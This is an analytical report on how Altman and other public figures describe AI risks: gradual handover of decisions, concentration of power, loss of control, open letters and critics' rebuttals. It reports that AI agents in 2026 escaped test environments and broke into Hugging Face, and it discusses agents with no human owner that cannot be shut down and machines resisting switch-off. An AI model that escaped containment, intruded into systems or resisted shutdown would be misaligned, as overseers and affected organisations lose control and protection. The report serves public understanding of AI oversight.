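A calculation shows how sensible people could end up always deferring to AI. Suppose a hospital asks both a surgeon and an AI whether each patient needs an operation. The surgeon is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 23% of patients (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80), and in those cases the AI will be right about 83% of the time (0.19 ÷ 0.23). If the surgeon can't tell when she is the one who is right, she will be right most often by always deferring to the AI.

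Once the surgeon always defers to the AI, she has little reason to form her own opinion, and after some years she may no longer be able to. The hospital then has nobody who could notice if the AI got worse. In Russell's off-switch game, a confident robot ignores an owner who makes too many mistakes. Here the surgeon applies the same reasoning to herself and chooses not to overrule the AI.

This can cause problems even though the patients are better off and people already rely on autopilots and navigation apps without calling it a disaster. The choice between living with pain and risking an operation depends on what the patient wants, and she may stop asking herself that if she gets used to following recommendations. A hospital can also return to human judgement only while it still has surgeons who can exercise it, and it may not be able to afford to keep them if rival hospitals cut their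 costs by dismissing theirs.

Gradual handover can also lead to the other dangers. People lose control if the AI later pursues aims they don't share and nobody is left who can run the hospital without it. If one company supplies the AI to every hospital and government, its owners could shape decisions everywhere by adjusting the AI's advice, which would concentrate power in their hands. Altman's description is close to Bengio and colleagues' slow route to loss of control, in which AI gains influence little by little, but he made it easier to recognise by starting with a teenager and a chatbot.

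### Power in few hands

Altman's statements in the spring and summer of 2026 were mainly about ownership. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold decentralised power. He preferred the second, and said OpenAI's goal was to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". The first future matches almost exactly the definition of concentration of power at the start of this report, and his argument against it doesn't depend on the companies having bad intentions.

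In the April text, Altman also mentioned models that might make it easier to create a pathogen, and wrote that AI's behaviour would become harder to predict. Wide access is an awkward remedy for misuse, since some people with access will want to create a pathogen. He accepted that OpenAI might sometimes have to give its users less freedom in order to make society more resilient.

In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, returned to the subject of concentrated power. They also gave a mild warning about handing control to AI, writing that automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous", and that people should keep the job of "deciding what is worth doing".

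Altman and Pachocki's first goal for OpenAI, however, was to build an automated AI researcher. They expected that by March 2028 AI systems might do a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff, and argued that without such help people would not make enough progress on alignment. This would hand over to AI part of the work on which human control depends. Altman and Pachocki required the researcher to remain "steerable" and "accountable", but people would have to be able to check that it was, which is the same problem that Good's condition about docility raises.

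In August Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a few companies or people would end up controlling AI and everyone else would have no say. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in ...* (2026) quotes him saying that the right approach is "for people to deeply control the future". By "people" he meant the public rather than a few companies, but by the autumn he was using very similar words to mean humans rather than machines. A reader who sees the words out of context therefore can't tell which danger he meant.

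TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reported that the August comments were believed to be aimed at Amodei. It also noted that Altman had expressed concern about AI acting autonomously and possibly escaping human control, so he had not dropped that fear over the summer.

### From escaping agents to a gradual handover

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Altman discussed the break-in with Allen at a G20 summit in North Carolina in early September (Allen 2026, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*). He said the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He expected progress on alignment and safety to set the pace of releases from then on.

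Altman did not want people to read too much into the break-in. He said caution was warranted because progress was so fast and models were becoming superhuman in many abilities. This warning about loss of control was vague, because he didn't describe what an uncontrolled model would do. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was more specific that week. Allen quotes his prediction of "sovereign agents" with no human owner, whose software would not run in any single place where somebody could shut it down.

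Altman was also reassuring at the summit. "It has all gone quite well so far," he told Allen. On stage he told the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that OpenAI's leaders were "pragmatic centrists" who wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism. He also said that "people should run the future, not AI".

In an interview on 11 September, the week Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made news, Altman discussed whether people can control more powerful AI at all. Shontell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that he said no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he needed to pause or stop development. That promise would help only if he recognised the danger while the systems could still be stopped, a point Wiener had made about off switches in 1959.

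By early November Altman had a new list of risks. The Chinese outlet DoNews (2026) reported that he told the podcaster Raj Shamani that AI could go out of control if people gradually handed control to autonomous AI, or if one person or entity monopolised the technology. TechRadar's *We can't get it back* used the phrase "really wrong" for the two outcomes, which fits better than "out of control" because a monopoly leaves somebody with a great deal of control.

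Altman's podcast answer keeps one of the three dangers from July 2025, gradual handover. It replaces the hostile party with a monopolist, who might or might not be hostile. It leaves out the AI that resists being switched off, though the summer's events had made that danger easier to take seriously. A podcast answer is not a complete theory, and Altman may have thought that an AI in rebellion was the last stage of a handover.

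On 18 November he appeared with Brockman at *The New York Times*' DealBook Summit. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he said people in Silicon Valley increasingly expected or even advocated a transfer of control to AI, and that he and Brockman both thought this a "terrible idea". They differed over the risks and how to prevent such a transfer. Сизов (2026), in *Сем Альтман застерігає від майбутнього, де штучний інтелект, а не люди, керуватиме процесом*, adds that Altman wondered how to prevent an accidental or deliberate handover given the pressure on companies and what their rivals might try.

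The handover at the hospital was accidental. A deliberate handover needs separate treatment because someone decides on it. Its advocates may sincerely believe that AI would govern better than people do, so it can pass the good-intentions test without being an accident. But if a few engineers made that decision for everyone, they would be exercising a power that nobody gave them. Power would be concentrated in their hands at the moment of the decision, even if they kept none of it afterwards.

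In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. But on stage twelve days earlier, Altman had blamed competition for the pressure to hand decisions to AI, since a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't. More rivals would therefore make a monopoly less likely but a handover to AI more likely, unless they all accepted the same limits.

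### Aligned, and still beyond control

Altman and Brockman asked for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This argument is new in Altman's warnings. In "The Gentle Singularity", he had presented solving alignment as the step that made it reasonable to spread superintelligence widely, but he now thought that solving it might not be enough.

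This is not loss of control as this report defines it, because a perfectly aligned AI does what people want and so never acts against them. Only the second half of the definition applies, that people could not correct or stop it. One could also object that if people want to stay in charge, a perfectly aligned AI would respect that wish, so an AI that pushed them aside would not be perfectly aligned.

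A weaker form of the argument still holds despite the objection. An AI could leave every decision to people and still present them with choices they don't understand, as happens to Altman's imaginary president. Nobody could check whether a system far beyond human understanding was perfectly aligned or only nearly aligned. If it was only nearly aligned, people might find out only after they had lost the ability to correct it, which would be ordinary loss of control. So it makes sense that Altman and Brockman wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

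Altman disagrees with Hinton on this point. Hinton thinks the best available outcome may be an AI mother that is aligned with people and beyond their control. Altman and Brockman want to prevent that outcome, if necessary by never building the machine. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) found that Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, all wanted humans to keep authority, but differed on whether humans could surrender it or might become unable to exercise it.

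### Did the evidence change, or the audience?

Altman's main worry has changed several times since 2015.

| When | Where | Danger he stressed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | His blog | A superhuman machine that doesn't care about people | Loss of control |
| May 2023 | US Senate | Job losses and manipulation of voters | Economic disruption and misuse |
| July 2024 | *The Washington Post* | Authoritarian states leading in AI | Concentration of power and misuse |
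| July 2025 | Federal Reserve conference | A hostile party with superintelligence | Misuse |
| April to August 2026 | OpenAI's website, a podcast | A few companies controlling AI | Concentration of power |
| September 2026 | Interviews with Axios and *Fortune* | Models outrunning the means of controlling them | Loss of control |
| November 2026 | A podcast, DealBook, OpenAI's website | People handing over decisions, or AI beyond their understanding | Neither misuse nor rebellion |

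One explanation is that Altman's views changed with the evidence. In 2015, the only machine to worry about was hypothetical. By 2023 chatbots could write propaganda, by 2025 many people were asking them for advice, and in 2026 agents broke into another company's systems. His emphasis on control in September came after the break-in, which fits this explanation.

The other explanation is that he chose which danger to emphasise to suit his audience. He talked to senators about jobs and elections, to readers of a Washington newspaper about authoritarian rivals, and to bankers about attacks on the financial system. When he criticised concentrated power in August 2026, he was competing with one of the few companies that might hold it. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) points out that the November statement appeared hours after Amodei had announced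 a delay to Anthropic's next model, and implies that Altman could do something about the pace of AI himself.

The table can't show whether new evidence or a different audience explains the change in Altman's emphasis, because both changed together. Statements he made to different people at about the same time are more useful. In May 2023 he gave senators a vague answer about his worst fear, and the same month he published an essay about systems more powerful than any earlier technology. New evidence can't explain a difference that arose within one month, but the senators' questions can, because they had asked him about jobs. Adapting to an audience like this is ordinary and doesn't show that he was insincere.

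The timing of the November statement is weaker evidence than Landymore implies. Constantin reports that Pachocki had proposed a shared way of measuring AI progress a week earlier, and Altman had been warning about gradual handover all month. OpenAI was therefore working on the subject before Amodei's announcement, though the announcement may have led it to publish sooner.

Altman's 2015 posts are good evidence that he did not invent his fear of losing control of AI to promote OpenAI. One commenter on the LessWrong page trusts them because Altman wrote them before he had a financial or reputational stake in such systems. But the posts show only what he thought then, and a person can keep repeating an old belief after it has become useful, or stop mentioning it when it becomes inconvenient.

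Altman changed his emphasis more than his list of dangers. He had already raised misuse, loss of control and a single dominant AI in 2015. The main addition was gradual handover, which he introduced in July 2025, a year before the break-in, so the break-in can't have caused it. The young people who consulted ChatGPT about everything are a likelier cause, because he cited them when he introduced the idea.

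In April 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would be open about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. In November he and Brockman offered part of an explanation, saying that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment. The pause is better evidence of concern than an interview because it cost the company money. But a historian would need Altman's private notes and correspondence from the weeks before each statement to learn whether his views changed before his public message did.

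## Open letters and what their signers meant

Hawking, Russell, Hinton and Altman also signed joint letters about AI after the 2014 article. A signature is weaker evidence of what a person thinks than a speech is. Speakers choose their own words and can add a "probably", as Hawking did on Reddit, and interviewers can ask them what they meant. A signer can only accept or decline a finished text, and its drafters want many names, so they tend to leave out whatever would put off a hesitant signer. People also sign for reasons that aren't in the text, such as wanting politicians to pay attention.

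We can infer even less from a missing signature. Someone who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, disliked one sentence, worked for a company that would have objected, or never seen the email asking them to sign.

The table covers seven of these letters. A question mark means it is unconfirmed whether the person signed. A dash means the person could not have signed, because he had died or because only employees of AI companies could sign.

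| Letter | Request | Danger | Signers | Hawking | Russell | Wilczek | Hinton | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | Unspecified pitfalls | 11,251 | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |
| Autonomous weapons, July 2015 | A ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control | Mainly misuse | Over 1,000 at launch (press reports) | Reported | Reported | ? | ? | ? |
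| Pause, March 2023 | Six months without training systems stronger than GPT-4 | Several, including loss of control | 30,000 to 50,000 | — | Yes | ? | No | No |
| Extinction, May 2023 | Treating the risk as a global priority | Extinction, with no cause given | Hundreds | — | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists and the public agree | Mainly loss of control | 134,015 | — | Yes | ? | Yes | No (as of October 2025) |
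| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools for slowing AI development | Progress too fast to manage | 1,324 by 2 August | — | — | — | — | ? |
| Containment, October 2026 | An international body, standards and a register of incidents | AI models that break out of tests and into other systems | 400 to 420 | — | Yes | ? | Yes | ? |

Most of the entries for the 2023 and 2025 texts come from an online guide, *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, rather than the published lists of signatories. Wilczek has no confirmed signature on any of the seven letters, so they are not evidence of his views.

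### Two letters in 2015

CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced the first letter on 11 January, when it had just over 70 signers, including Hawking and Russell. By the time a journal printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed. The Future of Life Institute's online version (2015) gives a total of 11,251.

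The letter is calm in tone. Its signers recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, thought AI might even help to eradicate disease and poverty, and mentioned danger only as "potential pitfalls". Its plainest line is "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A system can fail to meet that requirement because of a programming error, a badly chosen objective or resistance to its operators. Misuse is harder to include, because a fraudster's software does what the fraudster wants and breaks the requirement only if "we" means everybody.

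Almost anyone in the field could sign such a letter, and some people who signed it now disagree sharply. Hinton and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both signed, and in 2026 Huang dismissed Hinton's warnings. Huang may not have changed his mind, because someone can want reliable software and still think extinction is a fantasy. Hawking signed too, as did Murray Shanahan, whose university had presented him as less pessimistic than Hawking.

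Hinton's signature on the 2015 letter is poor evidence against his later statement that he hadn't known of the risks when he did his work. He had done much of that work long before 2015, and the letter's phrase "potential pitfalls" is too vague to show that he had any particular risk in mind.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published another letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Press reports named Hawking and Russell among the signers. The argument was mainly about misuse: if one major power built such weapons, others would follow, and cheap copies would eventually reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. Hawking made a similar point in his last book.

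Wilczek instead feared that artificial soldiers could turn paranoid even when serving a defensive army. But a ban would remove the weapons in either case, so someone worried only about malfunctions could have signed as readily as someone worried about warlords.

### The pause that few signers expected

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on AI developers to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter raised the prospect of propaganda, lost jobs, machines that replace people and a loss of control over civilisation, so readers with different fears could find their own in it. It also complained of an "out-of-control race", a phrase that refers to the companies' behaviour rather than to AI escaping human control.

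*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported over 50,000 signatures within two months. That September, The Guardian (2023) reported more than 30,000. Vetting may explain the difference, because the Future of Life Institute (2016) describes email checks, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review before it publishes a signature.

Russell signed, and explained why in an article a few days later. He recalled asking Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher who had studied GPT-4, whether the model had developed goals of its own. Bubeck answered, "We have no idea." Hinton, who still worked for Google in March, did not sign. Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company who did.

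Struckman and Kupiec, two students at MIT, wanted to know why less famous people had signed the letter. For a university course, they emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT, who seemed likely to respond to someone else from MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 replies. They spoke to 21 people, and the others answered in writing.

Almost none of these people signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Tegmark, who organised the letter, told *The Guardian* that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies either.

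Some signers hardly agreed with the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and an anonymous signer hadn't read the whole text. They signed because they wanted something else from it. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give companies cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to attract regulators, since he thought a thousand signatures would achieve nothing by themselves. Vardi valued a public statement from technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

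Their worries were just as varied. Many noted that developers don't understand their own models, but they expected different harms to follow. Some described misuse. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more common and more convincing, and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, expected criminals to clone people's voices and pretend to have kidnapped them. Most interviewees mentioned jobs. Others talked about people becoming attached to chatbots, the low-paid workers who label training data, or a few companies becoming more powerful than most states.

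A large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, came close to Russell's position and cited Wiener in support. James Koppel, a software researcher who worried most about extinction, thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build powerful AI, which is a stricter version of Hinton's rule about the bus.

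Struckman and Kupiec admit to "an exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Even a random sample of 37 would have a margin of error of up to 16 percentage points either way. The bigger problem is that 106 people never answered. If all of them had expected a pause, about three-quarters of the people contacted would have expected one, and the 37 replies would be the same. Most of the conversations also took place about a month or more after the letter came out, when no major developer had paused, and people tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

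The study can still show that certain kinds of signer exist. Vardi's case alone refutes the assumption that everyone who signed agreed with the text. But the study can't show what most of the tens of thousands of signers thought. MIT News quotes *Wired*'s summary that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". That fairly describes the people who replied, but a reader could easily take it to describe everyone who signed.

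### Extinction without a cause

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement. The signers, who included Hinton, Altman and Russell, wanted the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) reproduces the statement.

The sentence doesn't say how AI would cause extinction. The cause could be misuse, such as a terrorist's virus, or loss of control. The comparisons to nuclear war and pandemics leave both possibilities open, because a nuclear war can start by decision or by mistake, and a pandemic can start naturally, with a laboratory accident or with an attack. People who feared only terrorism could therefore sign alongside people who feared only loss of control, without compromising their views.

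The sentence doesn't propose a remedy either. It never mentions regulation, though Hogg describes the signers as "calling for urgent regulation of AI". A company head could sign it and keep building, whereas the pause letter would have required him to stop. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the heads of all the major AI companies signed.

The statement's vagueness suited its purpose. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders. He wanted to correct the belief that only "a handful of doomers" had such fears. A vague sentence is better for showing how many people are worried, because a precise one would lose signers whose worries were slightly different.

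Readers have to look to the signers' speeches for what the sentence leaves out, and the speeches don't always settle what a signer meant. Hogg reports that by October 2023 Hinton's biggest immediate worry was jobs, which is unrelated to extinction. Altman's main worry moved from loss of control in 2015 to misuse in 2025, and we can't tell from his signature which he had in mind when he signed between those years.

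Some later statements were more explicit. TIME reports that in June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees listed dangers ranging from inequality and manipulation to loss of control that might end in extinction. Three months later, an international group of scientists named both loss of control and malicious use (Fortune, 2024). Hinton backed that statement, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists him as a signer of the texts from the group's meetings in Beijing and Venice. His signature on the statement is a little more informative, because it at least shows that he accepted a text naming both dangers.

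### A ban with two conditions

The statement of 22 October 2025 is nearly as short as the extinction sentence, but its signers called for much more. They wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will happen "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The word "controllably" suggests a concern about losing control. The condition about the public could also attract people who mainly object to losing their jobs, or to a few companies deciding everyone's future. The guide to open letters mentions signers who are public figures from different political and religious backgrounds, and they presumably did not all have the same objection.

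SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) made the request sound broader than it was. The article defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do many tasks better than humans. Superintelligence would have to be much more capable than that, so a company could build AGI without breaking a ban on superintelligence.

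Hinton's signature does not fit easily with his proposal, two months earlier, for an AI that would care for humans as a mother does. Read strictly, the condition that AI be built "controllably" would rule out such a machine. He may have read the word loosely, or wanted the delay regardless of the exact terms. Russell's signature was more consistent with his earlier views, because he already wanted proof of safety before release.

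No head of an AI company had signed by the end of that month, but the shared limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 partly meet what the signers had asked for.

### Employees who wanted a brake

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. A copy of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers, of whom 267 were anonymous and 533 worked at Anthropic. The total had passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and was 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026).

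Altman is not among the executives at the top of the list, who include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki. But OpenAI's own statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, accepts that the world might one day need to pace AI's progress. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

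Seventy of the signers left public comments, and they understood the same request in different ways. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet and wanted only the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing down could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

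Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down "does not mean decrease pace of research and development" but means putting more of the industry's abilities into safety. Many readers would take slowing down to mean slower research and development. Lauren Deason of Meta signed but noted that "much more clarity" was needed about what pacing meant.

The commenters also disagreed about the danger. Michael Tontchev of Meta compared facing a rogue superintelligence to a chess game that people would lose, which is a fear of losing control. An anonymous colleague thought people had exaggerated the models' hacking skills but still feared attacks on hospitals, which suggests a concern about misuse. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, worried that many pause proposals would themselves concentrate power, and wanted to design something better before a crisis. Only about 6% of the signers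 commented, so it is unclear how common each view was.

### Scientists who wanted a better cage

Later letters that year had a narrower subject. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned that AI-enabled attacks would soon threaten hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet. Anyone who signs such a letter accepts at least its description of the harm and the victims.

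The scientists' letter of 13 October was about *containment*, or keeping an AI system inside the computing environment its developers have given it. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) reports about 400 signers from 34 countries, including Hinton. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* puts the number at 420 and also names Russell.

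The signers wanted an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of failures that would eventually be public. Until then, they wanted developers to keep such models off outside networks at first and accept independent oversight. They didn't think voluntary promises were enough. Without immediate changes, they wrote, the incidents would continue and do far more damage to critical infrastructure.

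The letter is a warning about loss of control in the broad sense, because some models had already escaped poorly secured tests and broken into other systems against their developers' wishes. But the signers put much of the blame on people, saying the failures came from irresponsible neglect of standard security practice and that better isolation could have prevented them.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and had signed the January 2015 letter, did not sign this one. According to Reuters, he thinks the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to humanity's existence. The signers also blamed bad engineering, so he may have objected to the international body or to the alarm around the letter, or he may have had no specific objection.

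According to Constantin, Hinton told *The Guardian* on the day he signed that people were "creating alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. He added that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". The letter's signers asked for isolated test networks and a register of accidents. A security engineer who found the talk of aliens absurd could have signed it just to protect a hospital's computers.

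## Critics who doubt the danger, and the incidents of 2026

Yann LeCun did not sign the containment letter, and he rejects the fear Hinton voiced on the day he signed it. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and then founded AMI Labs, which is working on a different kind of AI from today's language models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him calling Anthropic's Amodei "deluded".

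### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun thinks people fear clever machines because they confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave humans their drive to survive and compete, and that machines never went through that process. One of his favourite examples is the orangutan, which is nearly as clever as a person but mostly lives alone and shows no wish to dominate others.

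This is a good answer to the films, but the argument from subgoals doesn't depend on any such drive. Russell put that argument to LeCun in a public exchange online the same year. LeCun replied that a coffee robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee, and that nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. LeCun thereby concedes that the wrong objective could make a machine dangerous. The two men disagree about whether engineers can write good enough safeguards.

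LeCun has proposed a design he calls objective-driven AI. The machine predicts the result of each possible plan, gives each result penalty points, and chooses the plan with the fewest. Guardrails are extra penalties that engineers write in and the machine cannot change. For example, a robot might be able to fetch coffee in 10 seconds by knocking over a child, or in 25 seconds by walking round her. If each second adds 1 point and a guardrail adds 1,000 points for hurting someone, the plans score 1,010 and 25, so the robot walks round her.

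The guardrail works only if the prediction is right. If the robot fails to notice the child, it scores the fast plan at only 10 points and chooses it. A guardrail also covers only the harms that somebody thought of, which is the Midas problem. LeCun expects engineers to improve the guardrails by trial and correction, as they did with jet engines. Even if he is right, the AI agents of 2026 don't work this way, because they run on the language models he considers a dead end.

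In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he made other arguments. According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction because present AI isn't clever enough to control humanity. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, it only reproduces existing human knowledge. He expected gradual progress in many fields, so that no superhuman AI could suddenly appear and rule. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

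Software is a large exception, since breaking into a computer is mostly a matter of software. Hinton's warning concerns machines that don't exist yet, so the weakness of present AI doesn't contradict it. Gradual progress would help only if people noticed the early failures and corrected them in time. Jets are safe partly because regulators can keep a new model on the ground until its maker has shown that it is safe, which is close to what Russell wants for AI.

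El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, also criticizes the sudden scenario. He traces two 2025 predictions of near-certain doom to a chain of claims that began with Good: an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence, and its misaligned aims then kill people. The chances of the steps multiply, so if each of the three had an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of disaster would be 12.5%, which is far from certain but within Hinton's range. Disaster could also come without an intelligence explosion, through Wilczek's paranoid armies or Altman's gradual handover.

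Pinker shares LeCun's view of ambition. In his essay on Wiener, he argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that the ends come from somewhere else. Humans combine intelligence with a taste for power because they evolved by competing. He thinks anyone who expects the same of a machine is projecting alpha-male psychology onto it. He also finds the Midas scenario self-contradictory, because it requires engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and a machine that can outwit everyone but misunderstands a simple request.

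The people Pinker criticises also separate means from ends. If intelligence doesn't supply its own ends, a very intelligent machine could have bad ones, so the separation shows only that disaster isn't inevitable. His complaint about misunderstanding doesn't cover a machine that knows what people meant and pursues its task anyway, which is Hinton's real fear. Pinker's point about testing is harder to dismiss, and the events of 2026 are directly relevant to it, because AI systems that developers were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

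### A normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer an argument that depends less on the goals a machine might have. Their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies take decades to change the world because businesses have to reorganise, workers have to learn new skills, and regulators want evidence before the technology is used where mistakes are dangerous.

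Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power. They argue that however good a machine is at a task, its effect on the world depends on the money, equipment and authority that people let it use. They expect much of people's future work to consist of supervising AI, using methods from other branches of engineering, such as audits, automatic circuit breakers and the rule that a system gets only the permissions its job requires. They also argue that a machine that took instructions far too literally would fail at small jobs first, so nobody would trust it with large ones.

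They call catastrophic misalignment speculative rather than impossible, meaning that nobody knows enough to say whether its probability is above zero. A car insurer, by contrast, can't say who will crash but knows roughly how many drivers will. Because of this uncertainty, they prefer policies that make sense under many different assumptions, such as strengthening society's defences. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands, since that would concentrate power.

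This argument assumes that people will use the controls they have, and that AI systems will stay within the permissions people give them. It is also much more convincing about hospitals and banks than about AI companies. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new system, but an AI company uses its newest models months before any customer does.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender object mainly to the effect of the warnings. In March 2023, they and two co-authors replied to the pause letter that AI's harms already exist and come from the acts of people and companies. They listed exploited workers, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. In their view, talk of powerful digital minds draws attention away from these harms and exaggerates what the products can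 do. *The AI Con*, Bender's 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, argues that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise both promote the same hype.

Many others have said that talk of extinction is a distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists pieces along these lines in outlets such as *The Guardian* and *MIT Technology Review*. This claim is about what people pay attention to, so researchers can test it.

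Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Hoes put the total sample at 10,800 people, as quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, some about immediate harms such as bias, and some about AI's benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

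Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, their concern about present harms should have fallen. Participants worried much more about these harms than about extinction. The sample was large enough to detect a substantial shift. With 3,600 people in each of two groups, for example, the margin of error on a difference between them would be at most about 2.3 percentage points.

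In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The qualification is justified, because participants read a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of such headlines. People can also give every danger the highest score on a questionnaire, whereas a Senate committee with time for twelve hearings a year has to divide them between subjects such as extinction and discrimination.

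*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention unsettled. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

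An experiment on legislators would be hard to run, and individual cases support both sides. At Altman's 2023 Senate hearing, the frightening sentence from his blog led into a discussion of jobs and elections, so it may have brought those subjects more attention. But when a government hires an engineer to test models for dangerous abilities, that engineer isn't checking the software used to decide who gets welfare payments.

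Warnings about extinction may also hold the public's attention less well than warnings about nearby harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the message is about nearby harms, such as losing a job, strained relationships or poor mental health. They write that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long. This gives people who want AI regulated a practical reason to follow Gebru and Bender's advice, even if the distraction claim is wrong about individuals.

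### The break-in at Hugging Face

When Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment speculative, most of the evidence for it came from arguments and staged experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported a real case, a break-in at Hugging Face that it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in August.

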